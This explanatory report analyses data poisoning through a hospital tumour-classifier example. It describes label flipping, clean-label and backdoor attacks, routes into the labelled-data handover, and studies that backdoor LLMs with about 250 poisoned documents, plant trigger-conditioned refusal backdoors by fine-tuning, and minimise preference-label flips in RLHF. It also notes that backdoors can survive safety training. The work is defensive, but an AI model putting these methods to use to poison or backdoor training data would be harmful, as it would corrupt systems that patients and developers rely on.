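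Staff would probably notice an indiscriminate attack when they test the model, provided the test labels have not been altered. By then the hospital has already paid for a training run, which is why *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* calls this an effective denial-of-service attack. If the hospital keeps its old model until the new one passes its tests, the attack mostly causes delay.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which is easier with a flexible model. If the hospital uses the nearest-neighbour classifier and the attacker relabels the 8 as healthy, the model classifies readings between 7.5 and 8.5 as healthy and all others as before. The same false label would move the averaging classifier's cut-off to 5.75 and affect a different set of patients. NIST's targeted category also includes subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker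 poisons a whole group that shares some features. Relabelling trucks as cars in the street recordings was close to a subpopulation attack.

Poisoning can also serve the third goal. NIST cites research in which attackers who altered training data could more easily learn general facts about it, such as the proportion of records with a sensitive characteristic.

### What the attacker controls

NIST calls the ability to insert or modify training examples "training data control". It uses a separate term, "label limit", for attackers who cannot choose the labels. Together these terms distinguish three positions in the hospital.

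A doctor or annotator who enters false answers controls only the labels. This attack is called label flipping, and it can serve any of the goals in the table. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi cite a 2023 study by Jha and colleagues in which carefully chosen labels were enough to plant a backdoor, so limiting annotators to a fixed set of answers does not rule out backdoors.

A patient who uploads an altered image controls the image but not its label, because a doctor adds the label afterwards. NIST calls this kind of attack clean-label poisoning. It can do as much harm as a false label. In the blood test example, suppose the attacker leaves the six readings alone and adds a seventh, 15, labelled "diseased". The diseased average rises to (7 + 8 + 9 + 15) / 4 = 9.75 and the cut-off moves to 5.875, just as it did when the attacker relabelled the 7. Checking the labels would not reveal this attack, because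 all seven are correct.

Early attacks on spam filters worked similarly. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could send spam containing many words from legitimate emails. These emails were correctly labelled as spam, but the filter came to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. NIST also points to malware detection, where attackers can submit files but antivirus software or another outside source decides the labels. On the file-scanning service VirusTotal, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, which led to the family being misclassified.

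Clean-label attacks can also target one patient. In a method that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018, the attacker slightly alters a harmless image until the model's internal representation of it matches that of a chosen target image. In a hospital, an attacker would alter a healthy scan so that it still looked healthy to a doctor but its representation in the model matched that of the target patient's tumour scan. The doctor would correctly label the altered scan "no tumour", and a model trained on it would then tend to label the target's scan "no tumour" as well.

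Cinà and colleagues write that this attack works only when the hospital adapts an existing model and keeps the part that computes the representation fixed, because retraining that part removes the match. NIST, however, also lists the attack for training that updates the entire model. Retraining the entire model may make the attack harder, but a hospital should not rely on it as a complete defence.

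An intruder at the handover controls both examples and labels, since doctors have already added the labels by then. Jaal mentions clean-label poisoning as a threat to this flow, but in NIST's sense the term fits the raw data better, because an attacker there can alter scans but doesn't control the labels. An intruder at the handover might still leave the labels correct to avoid notice. Cinà and colleagues would count that as clean-label poisoning, because they define it by whether the label seems to match the content.

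### Why a backdoor survives ordinary testing

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. One of their models classified normal traffic signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

A second input to the blood test shows how this happens. Let m be 1 if a patient's record contains a certain mark and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds marked records with high readings and the label "healthy". A model trained on these might calculate

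score = reading − 5 − 10 · m

and call a patient diseased if the score is above zero. Ordinary patients have no mark, so the last term is zero and they get the same answers as before. A test on ordinary patients therefore gives the same accuracy. With the mark, any reading up to 15 counts as healthy.

Honest data does not correct this, however much there is, because under the logistic regression rule each record changes the weight on the mark in proportion to (y − p) · m, which is zero for every record without the mark. Once the weight is large enough to fit the marked records, their errors are close to zero, so those records have little effect on the rest of the model.

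The separation is less exact in a deep network, where most parameters affect many answers. Cinà and colleagues note that the attack depends on a model flexible enough to learn both the real task and the attacker's. The attacker, however, needs to know almost nothing about the model.

Later backdoors are harder to see. Some use a different, invisible trigger for each image, although these take much more computation to create. Others use ordinary objects such as sunglasses or earrings to fool face recognition. Clean-label backdoors leave every label correct. NIST considers them more realistic but says they typically need more poisoned examples.

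A backdoor also works only if someone presents the trigger after the model is released. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. In the hospital, the attacker would have to tamper with a query or get the mark into the scan, for instance by having a patient wear a small object. A check on incoming queries might therefore stop a backdoor that nobody found in the training data.

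*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that a US intelligence research programme on backdoors found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts from ordinary data. For example, a model might recognise cows by the grass behind them. If a hospital scans all its sickest patients on one machine, the model may learn to treat that machine's printed marks as a sign of disease. An outsider who discovered the shortcut could exploit it as a trigger without poisoning any data.

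### Routes to the handover

An attacker can reach the labelled data on its way to training in four main ways, and each gives a different degree of control.

| Route | What the attacker can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Read, alter, add or drop records in transit | Needs a position on the connection and a way around its protections |
| Replay | Send genuine batches again | Cannot create new false labels |
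| Impersonating data engineering | Send an invented dataset | Needs the training server to accept the sender, and data that looks genuine |
| Compromising data engineering | Alter the data before it leaves | Needs access to the server or its software |

Interception gives full control only if the attacker can change records without the training server detecting the change. If each record carries a valid signature, the attacker may still be able to drop some records. In the blood test, dropping the 7 raises the cut-off to 5.25, even though the five remaining labels are all correct.

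Replaying genuine records is enough to shift a model. If an attacker sends the 3 and the 9 three more times each, the averages become 2.5 and 8.5 and the cut-off moves to 5.5. More copies cannot move it as far as 6, because the averages always stay below 3 and 9. This limit does not apply to false labels. Replaying an old batch, like replaying an old model, can also bring back errors that staff have since corrected.

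An impersonator can choose every example and every label, but producing thousands of believable scans is difficult. An attacker who has copied an earlier handover can instead send back the real data with a few changes.

An attacker inside data engineering can alter labels before anyone signs or encrypts them, so protecting the connection doesn't prevent the tampering. Jaal and Bahsi list privilege escalation, malware and software flaws among the ways an attacker can get in. A malicious code library is another.

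OWASP points out that some datasets consist of links to files instead of the files themselves, so a handover may not include the files. If a hospital sends a list of labels and scan locations, an attacker with write access to the image store can replace a healthy scan with one that shows a tumour. The list would still arrive unaltered, but its "no tumour" label for that scan would now be wrong.

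## How many altered examples are enough

An attacker who can reach the labelled data must alter enough of it to affect the model without attracting attention. Researchers have reported successful attacks that altered between 0.00016% and 20% of a training set. Much of this variation depends on what the attacker wanted the model to do and how much unaltered data contradicted that behaviour.

### Early experiments on medical data

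The hospital case draws on two older studies. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) added malicious examples they had generated to training data, testing five healthcare datasets and six learning algorithms. Depending on the attacker's goal, the added examples made a model favour one chosen class or make errors of every kind. The attacker could succeed knowing only statistics about the training data, and in some cases without any access to it, though with less effect.

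In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked models that predict a number instead of a class. In their medical test, the models predicted a patient's weekly dose of the blood thinner warfarin, so the dose was the label. The attacker added invented patient records, choosing both the features and the dose, and left the genuine records unchanged. The table shows how much predicted doses changed when invented records made up 20% of the training set. Ridge and LASSO are two common forms of linear regression, which predicts the dose as a weighted sum of the patient's features.

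| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. If that dose rose by 139%, the patient would take about 72 mg.

The paper's introduction gives 93.5% as the average dosage change for three quarters of patients. The detailed results list it as a quantile, so it is the smallest change in that group and the average must be higher. Jagielski and colleagues fixed a programming error in their proposed defence in a corrected version of the paper, which repeats the introduction's dosage figures.

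The number of invented records was small because the dataset was small. The team trained on a third of the data from 1,400 patients, or about 467 genuine records, so a poisoning rate of 20% meant adding about 117 invented records. At a rate of 8%, or about 41 invented records, half of the patients still had their dose changed by 75% or more.

The strongest version of this attacker knew the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. But the attack on the warfarin models worked slightly better when the attacker had only a substitute dataset, raising the error 9% further for LASSO and 30% further for ridge. Keeping the training data secret would therefore have given little protection, at least against someone who knew the features and the algorithm and could find similar patients.

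Other features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it would be in a hospital. Each patient had 167 features after processing, which is many for a linear model with fewer than 500 training records. The attacker also wanted large errors for everyone, which staff would notice as soon as they tested the model on clean data. The paper's comparison with earlier work also favours the new attack, because the older attack came from research on classification and could not adjust the numerical labels. The new attack raised the error by up to 6.83 times as much as the older one.

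*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) later presented a black-box attack on regression and applied it to a real medical task. This addresses the objection about the attacker's knowledge, but this attack, too, targets models that predict numbers rather than classes such as "tumour" and "no tumour".

### A required share or a required count

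The warfarin experiment used only one dataset size, so it cannot show whether the attacker needed to alter a fixed share of the records (20%) or a fixed number (117). In a much larger dataset, 20% would be far more than 117 records.

| Size of dataset | 250 altered items as a share | Items needed to alter 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 25,000 |

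If an attack must alter a fixed share of the training examples, a hospital becomes safer by collecting more data, because a dishonest doctor would have to falsify thousands of labels. If the attack needs only a fixed number of them, more data gives no protection. It may make the attack easier, because a larger dataset usually has more contributors, and reviewers check a smaller part of it.

In the blood test from the previous section, the effect of relabelling depends on the share of patients relabelled. With six patients, relabelling the reading of 7 as healthy moved the cut-off from 5 to 5.875. With 600 patients, 100 at each of the six readings, relabelling one of the 7s moves the cut-off only to 5.01, because the averages also include 299 correctly labelled diseased patients and 300 healthy ones. To move it to 5.875 again, the attacker has to relabel all 100 of the 7s, which is again a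 sixth of the data.

Clean records without the trigger do not correct a backdoor, so the attack may need only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the attacker's rule.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The largest test of this idea used language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The rest were models of the two smaller sizes, which received half or twice as much text per parameter.

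The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a passage of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the finished model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

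The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the attack was just as effective when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

These documents had no labels, because they were used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The result therefore doesn't establish that 250 false labels would corrupt a tumour classifier. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

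Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to training on labelled data, because fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model using questions paired with sample answers, which serve as labels. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attacker supplied complete pairs, so both the example and its label were malicious. The number of poisoned pairs needed for the attack to work barely changed as the total rose from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs.

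The team fitted a formula to these runs. If n is the total number of pairs and β the number of poisoned ones, the success rate is roughly

S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so n has less influence. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned pairs when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more pairs for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same runs, so using this one far outside the tested range would be unwise.

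The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public interface to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs at all three dataset sizes. Training settings mattered more than the amount of data. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, raised the number of poisoned pairs needed from 20 to 90.

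For every poisoned pair, the Llama experiment included one honest pair in which the model refused a harmful request. The data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless questions on other subjects. The runs therefore measure the effect of adding irrelevant data, and a hospital cannot conclude from them what happens when more honest examples contradict the false ones, as the 599 unaltered patient records do in the blood test.

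### False medical text

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested poisoning with false medical claims and no trigger, in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they started from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. These topics come up more than 14 million times in the Pile. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the result repeated the false claims and also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

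The team then reduced the share of misinformation to 0.001% of all the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained errors. An unpoisoned model also makes mistakes, so the increase is more informative than the total. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 false articles, containing one million of the 100 billion training tokens, led to 4.8% more harmful content, which is a modest effect. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, adds that widely used medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

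This attacker only needs to publish articles where a web crawler will find them, and the text can be invisible to human readers. Again, the text had no labels.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles. They held the percentage constant, and 0.001% of Llama 2's two trillion tokens is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. If the count were constant instead, the original 2,000 articles would be enough. Both figures are extrapolations, and we can't assume that Souly and colleagues' result supports the lower one, because their trigger appeared nowhere in the clean text, whereas any large collection of web pages contains a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines and surgery.

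Researchers have also poisoned medical models during fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. The study used real patient data and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable. Poisoning the fine-tuning data is closer to the hospital's situation than planting false articles on the web, because the attacker supplies examples of the task itself.

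### Changing nothing but preference labels

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who falsifies preferences between pairs of answers but cannot change the questions or answers.

The study examines whether fewer flips could have the same effect as an existing attack, RLHFPoison, which flips 5% of the preferences so that the trained model writes longer answers. In the basic version of the theory, a reward model scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. The labels affect the weights only through a total, to which each pair of answers contributes the difference between their features. Two sets of flips that change this total equally therefore produce the same reward model. For example, with one feature, flipping a single pair with a difference of 2 has the same effect as flipping two pairs with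 a difference of 1 each.

Finding the cheapest set is then a standard optimisation problem:

minimise Σ |ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

θ_O holds the original labels, θ_A the labels after the existing attack, and ζ the changes made by the attack that alters fewer labels. Column i of Φ is the difference in features for pair i. There is one equation per feature and one unknown per pair, so the attacker can alter fewer labels only when there are more pairs than features.

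| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20% to 30% |

After the team set aside a fifth of the smallest dataset for testing, 3,056 comparisons were left for training, fewer than the 3,072 features in the smallest of the three models. In the largest dataset, flipping 5% of the labels takes 8,040 flips, which the best reduction lowers to about 5,600, or 3.5%.

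In practice, the attack with fewer flips did not always have the same effect. The smallest model's answers became 55% longer on average with the full 8,040 flips but only 27% longer with 5,600, so using 30% fewer flips halved the effect. The theory also assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label, whereas a real annotator can only choose one answer or the other. It further assumes that the attacker has the whole labelled dataset and knows the structure of the reward model, which would be realistic for an intruder at the handover but not for a single annotator.

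These are still thousands of flips, far more than 250. The study started from an attack at 5% and reduced the number of flips it needed, but did not look for the smallest number that causes harm. The attack also differs from a backdoor because it aims to lengthen answers to ordinary questions, for which honest annotators have supplied thousands of contrary preferences.

### Malware detectors that keep retraining

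Companies that detect malware collect new files every day and retrain their detectors on them. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested what happens when an attacker feeds altered files into such a pipeline. The attacker did not know the detector's training data but used similar features and trained a substitute model on public files. The altered files were working malware with harmless-looking material added, such as extra entries in the list of outside functions a program uses.

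The experiment then assumed that the company labelled these files "benign". When they made up 2.85% of the data, the detector's recall, the share of malicious files it catches, fell from 94.7% to 86.0%, so it missed 140 of every 1,000 malicious files instead of 53. When the company labelled the same files correctly, performance remained stable, so the altered examples did harm only when they carried false labels.

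Poisoning a larger share of the data did not do more damage. With more heavily altered files making up 5% to 7% of the data, recall was about 93%. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that the lightly altered files lay closer to the boundary between malicious and benign, where a false label has more influence. The percentage of poisoned files alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack, even within one experiment.

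The loss may also be easier to repair than it looks. A detector gives each file a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. After the attack, the threshold was 0.79 instead of 0.60, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. ROC AUC, the usual measure of how well a detector ranks malicious files above benign ones, hardly changed and rounds to 0.992 both before and after the attack. A lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost recall, but with more false alarms.

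The team ran these tests on a subset of 12,500 files and poisoned the pipeline only once, whereas a real attacker could poison it again at every retraining. When measuring the damage, the team also assumed that the altered files would be mislabelled. With the lightest alteration, which did the most harm, only 2.9% of malicious files went from "malicious" to "benign" in the attacker's own substitute model. Getting such files mislabelled may be the harder part of the attack.

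### Whether later clean training removes the effect

In these experiments, an attack usually counts as successful if the model misbehaves right after training on the poison. The effect can fade if the developer continues training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia, an open language model, a backdoor that switched the output to German weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. The rate depended on how the team had spread the poison through the earlier data. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the beginning, a long run of clean examples eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

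Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The team trained GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, and about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the team could choose these examples because it knew what the backdoor did, and a hospital that doesn't know its model has a backdoor can't do this.

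However, Alber and colleagues found that further training on instructions did not correct the false medical claims. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

How long poisoning affects a hospital's model depends largely on how the hospital retrains it. If it continues from last month's parameters and uses only new, clean scans, the old poison may gradually lose its influence. If it trains from scratch each month on everything it has collected, it reuses the false labels every time and never follows them with training on clean data alone. Adding new scans then weakens the attack only if its success depends on the share of altered examples in the data.

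### Which results apply to labels

Only some of these experiments concern the kind of data that crosses the handover.

| Experiment | What the attacker changed or added | Amount | Access or knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Examples and labels | 8% to 20% of records | Training data or a substitute, features, algorithm |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only | 3.5% to 5% of preferences | All labelled data, structure of the reward model |
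| Dolejš and colleagues | Examples, with false labels | 2.85% of files | Similar features, public files |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Examples and labels | Tens of pairs | Ability to add pairs |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Unlabelled text | 250 documents | Ability to add documents |
| Alber and colleagues | Unlabelled text | 0.001% of tokens | Ability to publish online |

The smallest percentages come from experiments on unlabelled text. In the experiments on labelled data, backdoor attacks used small fixed numbers of altered examples, while attacks on ordinary inputs altered several per cent of the data. No experiment in the table flipped the labels of ordinary medical images while varying the amount of honest data, so the table does not show how many flipped labels a tumour classifier can withstand.

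Some writing on healthcare security overlooks this distinction. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review, states that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor in a healthcare system, regardless of the size of the dataset. In its example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the model then misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The arithmetic is correct (250 images are 0.025% of the set), but the case is hypothetical, and it describes errors on ordinary patients without mentioning a trigger. Unaltered scans from the same groups would conflict with the poisoned ones.

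Whether 250 images could do this depends on how many clean scans of early lung cancer in the affected groups the training set holds. The poison would make up 20% of that category if there were 1,000 clean scans, but only about 1.2% if there were 20,000. The poison's share of the category also explains Dahme's result with street recordings, where the false labels covered about a quarter of the trucks in the training set but only around half a per cent of all the recordings.

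A hospital should not express its tolerance for false labels as a percentage of the whole dataset. For poisoning that causes errors on ordinary patients, it can count the examples of each condition and check how many people or accounts could alter a substantial share of those for the rarest conditions. For backdoors, it is safer to assume an attacker needs only a few dozen to a few hundred examples, however large the dataset becomes.

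## Whether labelled data should be protected first

Jaal and Bahsi write that attackers may be particularly interested in the integrity of labelled data. They give this as a reason to distrust the handover and draw a boundary, but they don't claim that a hospital should protect labels before anything else.

An argument for protecting labelled data first might go as follows. Labels define what the model learns, and much of the pipeline's value is in one small labelled dataset. Ordinary checks accept false labels, which then damage every model trained on the dataset, and the same labels are often used to evaluate the model. Each of these premises is at least partly true, but several also apply to other things an attacker could alter.

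### Testing the premises

Labels define what a model learns in supervised learning, but much modern training uses no human labels. An organisation that trains only on raw text has no labels to protect first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. Supervised learning was the most common method, used by 56.8%, but 41.7% worked with unlabelled data.

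The hospital's tumour classifier still depends on labels if the hospital starts with a model that someone else has trained. Adapting that model takes fewer labelled scans than training a new one, so each label has more influence. Twenty-five false labels make up 0.25% of a set of 10,000 scans but 5% of a set of 500. Adapting existing models is common. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 48.1% of 271 surveyed practitioners adapted models from third parties.

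The small size of a label table is a better reason to protect it early than the work it represents, because backing up the table and comparing copies takes little time or storage. If a doctor needs two minutes per scan, labelling 10,000 scans takes about 333 hours, and an intruder could copy or alter those labels in seconds. But a finished model is also a single file that represents months of work, so the work involved doesn't justify protecting labels before the model.

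Labels have a stronger claim to being protected first because they are difficult to check. A finished model has one correct version, and a hash shows whether the file in the registry matches it. A hash of the label table shows only that the table hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. To find out whether the label on a medical scan was right in the first place, a doctor has to look at the scan again.

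Altered labels can also do damage for a long time. A false label in a stored training set affects every model trained on that set until someone corrects it, whereas a model substituted by an attacker lasts only until the next release. A malicious line in the training code would last as long as a false label. A false diagnosis in a patient's medical record could last longer, because data engineers might extract it again after repairing the training set.

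The last premise, that the same labels are used to evaluate the model, is a stronger reason to protect the source of the labels than the handover. An attack on the handover leaves the validation labels intact, so monitoring may still reveal it, but an intruder inside data engineering can alter both the training and validation labels. A hospital that gives labels priority should therefore start with the labelling tool and the label store.

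### Easier targets and easier ways in

An attacker who can alter the handover may also be able to replace the finished model, which gives more direct control over its predictions. This is a serious objection to protecting labelled data first if one account can write to both the label store and the registry, as the scheduler's account could in the earlier example. A registry may also be easy to enter. The security company Trend Micro reported finding 1,453 AI models, with exploitable vulnerabilities, in the registries it examined.

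However, many people who can alter labels can't replace the model. A dishonest annotator has no access to the registry, and neither does an intruder who has broken only into data engineering, so altering labels is their way to change the model.

An attacker who could either replace the model or alter the training labels would choose according to their goal. Replacing the model works immediately, but the attacker has to build a convincing substitute, a hash check can expose it, and the next release overwrites it. Altered labels have no effect until the next training run, and the result is less certain, but they are harder to find. An attacker who wanted to cause harm on a particular day would probably replace the model, while one who wanted the model to keep missing one kind of tumour would have reason to alter the labels.

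Another objection is that outsiders can reach raw data more easily than the handover. They seldom have access to finished training sets. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, while 39.5% let third parties query the model.

Attackers may not need much access to the raw data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Outsiders can sometimes cause false labels without access to anyone's training set, too. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues got antivirus programs to label harmless Android apps as malicious, and detectors trained on those labels learned the mistake.

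A hospital that protected its labels only from the handover onwards would miss attacks like this one, in which an outsider alters the raw data. However, such an outsider usually has less choice over which examples receive false labels than an intruder who can edit the finished dataset.

The objection to protecting labelled data first that has the most support in security practice is that intruders usually get in through people, passwords and software. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on models. Their paper draws on input from 23 experts, but for this claim they cite studies from 2023 and 2024 and offer no new data.

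This objection is about which protection to fund first, and the labels are just as valuable either way. An intruder may steal a password to change labels, and better password security would then protect them. It would also protect the model, the code and the patients' records, which is a good reason to fund it before any defence that protects only labels.

### What practitioners fear

Microsoft's guidance seems to support protecting labelled data first. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because the field had no standard ways to detect or mitigate it and because developers depended on unvetted public datasets. The second reason does not apply to a hospital that collects and labels its own scans.

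In the same guidance, Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning "critical", but they also give that rating to several other attacks, including targeted evasion. They rate indiscriminate poisoning lower, as "important".

Some of the same Microsoft employees then interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity and five in healthcare, and asked which attack would affect them most (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*).

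| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering private training data) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) | 2 |
| Attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies | 0 |

Organisations in the interviews chose poisoning most often, but this is weak support for ranking it first. The counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The question covered the effect of an attack but not its likelihood. Kumar and colleagues suggest that publicity may have influenced the answers, since many people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. Marshall and Kumar helped to write both the interview study and the guidance, so the two are not fully independent.

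The interviewees still emphasised traditional security when they talked about their daily work. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the top threat and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Nobody chose software dependencies as the most harmful target, although attackers used that route when they compromised LiteLLM in 2026.

In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, some practitioners explained why they don't worry about poisoning. The most common reason, given in 14 answers, was that outsiders had no access to the data. In nine answers, practitioners said the attack did not apply to their work, and in eight they doubted that anyone would attempt it. One respondent felt safe because the training data came from the organisation's own clinical studies. Using internal data rules out many outsiders, but the staff who run the studies and label the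 results could still alter the data.

The 2023 survey is similarly limited. Grosse and colleagues asked about access that third parties were known to have, so the answers provide little evidence about insiders or intruders with stolen passwords. The survey is more useful for judging research on poisoning. In 13 of the 16 poisoning studies in an earlier review, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 11% of respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources. Most used either no public data or much more.

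Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. The title refers to the calculations researchers use to find the smallest change that will fool a model. The team found no incident based on such calculations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. They also examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone, and in the ones the team studied closely, the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades. The team concludes that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should consider cost when they model threats.

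This evidence concerns evasion and does not justify dismissing label attacks. A dishonest annotator only has to click the wrong answer, which requires no gradient computation. Attackers' preference for simple methods makes carefully optimised label flips less likely but crude ones more plausible.

More recent surveys add little. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, too few to rank threats, and recruited them at a 2023 conference and through a university's alumni network. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies poisoning, including label flipping, as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk, which fits the evidence from practitioners.

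### Confirmed cases of deliberate poisoning

People have deliberately poisoned real systems, mostly through channels open to the public. The best-documented case involves the labels Gmail users create when they mark messages as spam or not spam, which Google's filter learns from. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them made the filter worse.

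Attackers can also use false reports to harm someone else. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, and a black-market advertisement about using Google's systems against a competitor. Hospital staff who disliked a clinic or product might have a similar motive to report its results as wrong.

Cinà and colleagues count Tay as a real case of poisoning. They also describe extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens with wheels and tagged them "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Only the tags were false, so this attack closely resembles label flipping.

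The manipulated ransomware samples on VirusTotal are a less certain case. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at McAfee noticed that all the samples had the same compile time and traced them to a tool that rewrites a program's code automatically. Some of the resulting files didn't run but were still labelled as members of the ransomware family. Someone clearly produced the files on purpose, but the motive is unknown.

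The case most relevant to a hospital comes from the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. An anonymous respondent reported that a partner company's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. These labellers had a motive and legitimate access, and needed no technical skill. However, this is also the least detailed case, and the survey's only other report of poisoning is vague.

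None of these cases involved an intruder altering labels on their way from one team to another. Such attacks may be rare, but they may also be hard to notice. A few dozen changes in a private label store don't produce the visible spike that thousands of false spam reports do. Even when staff notice a problem, they may not recognise it as an attack. In the same survey, 17.3% of respondents said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five people described a recognisable attack on machine learning, and two of them doubted that it was intentional.

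### Ranking a hospital's own flows

Surveys of other organisations can't tell a hospital which of its flows needs protection most. It can make its own ranking by estimating four things for each flow: how easily an attacker could reach it, how much harm the attack would do, how soon staff would notice, and how long recovery would take. A simple formula combines them:

expected harm per year = p · e · (d + r)

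Here p is the chance of a successful attack in a year, e is the number of extra tumours missed per day, d is the number of days until staff notice the attack, and r is the number of further days until a sound model is back in use. If staff have the same chance q of noticing the attack each day, d is 1/q on average. The formula assumes that doctors work without the model during recovery and miss as many extra tumours as they did with the faulty one.

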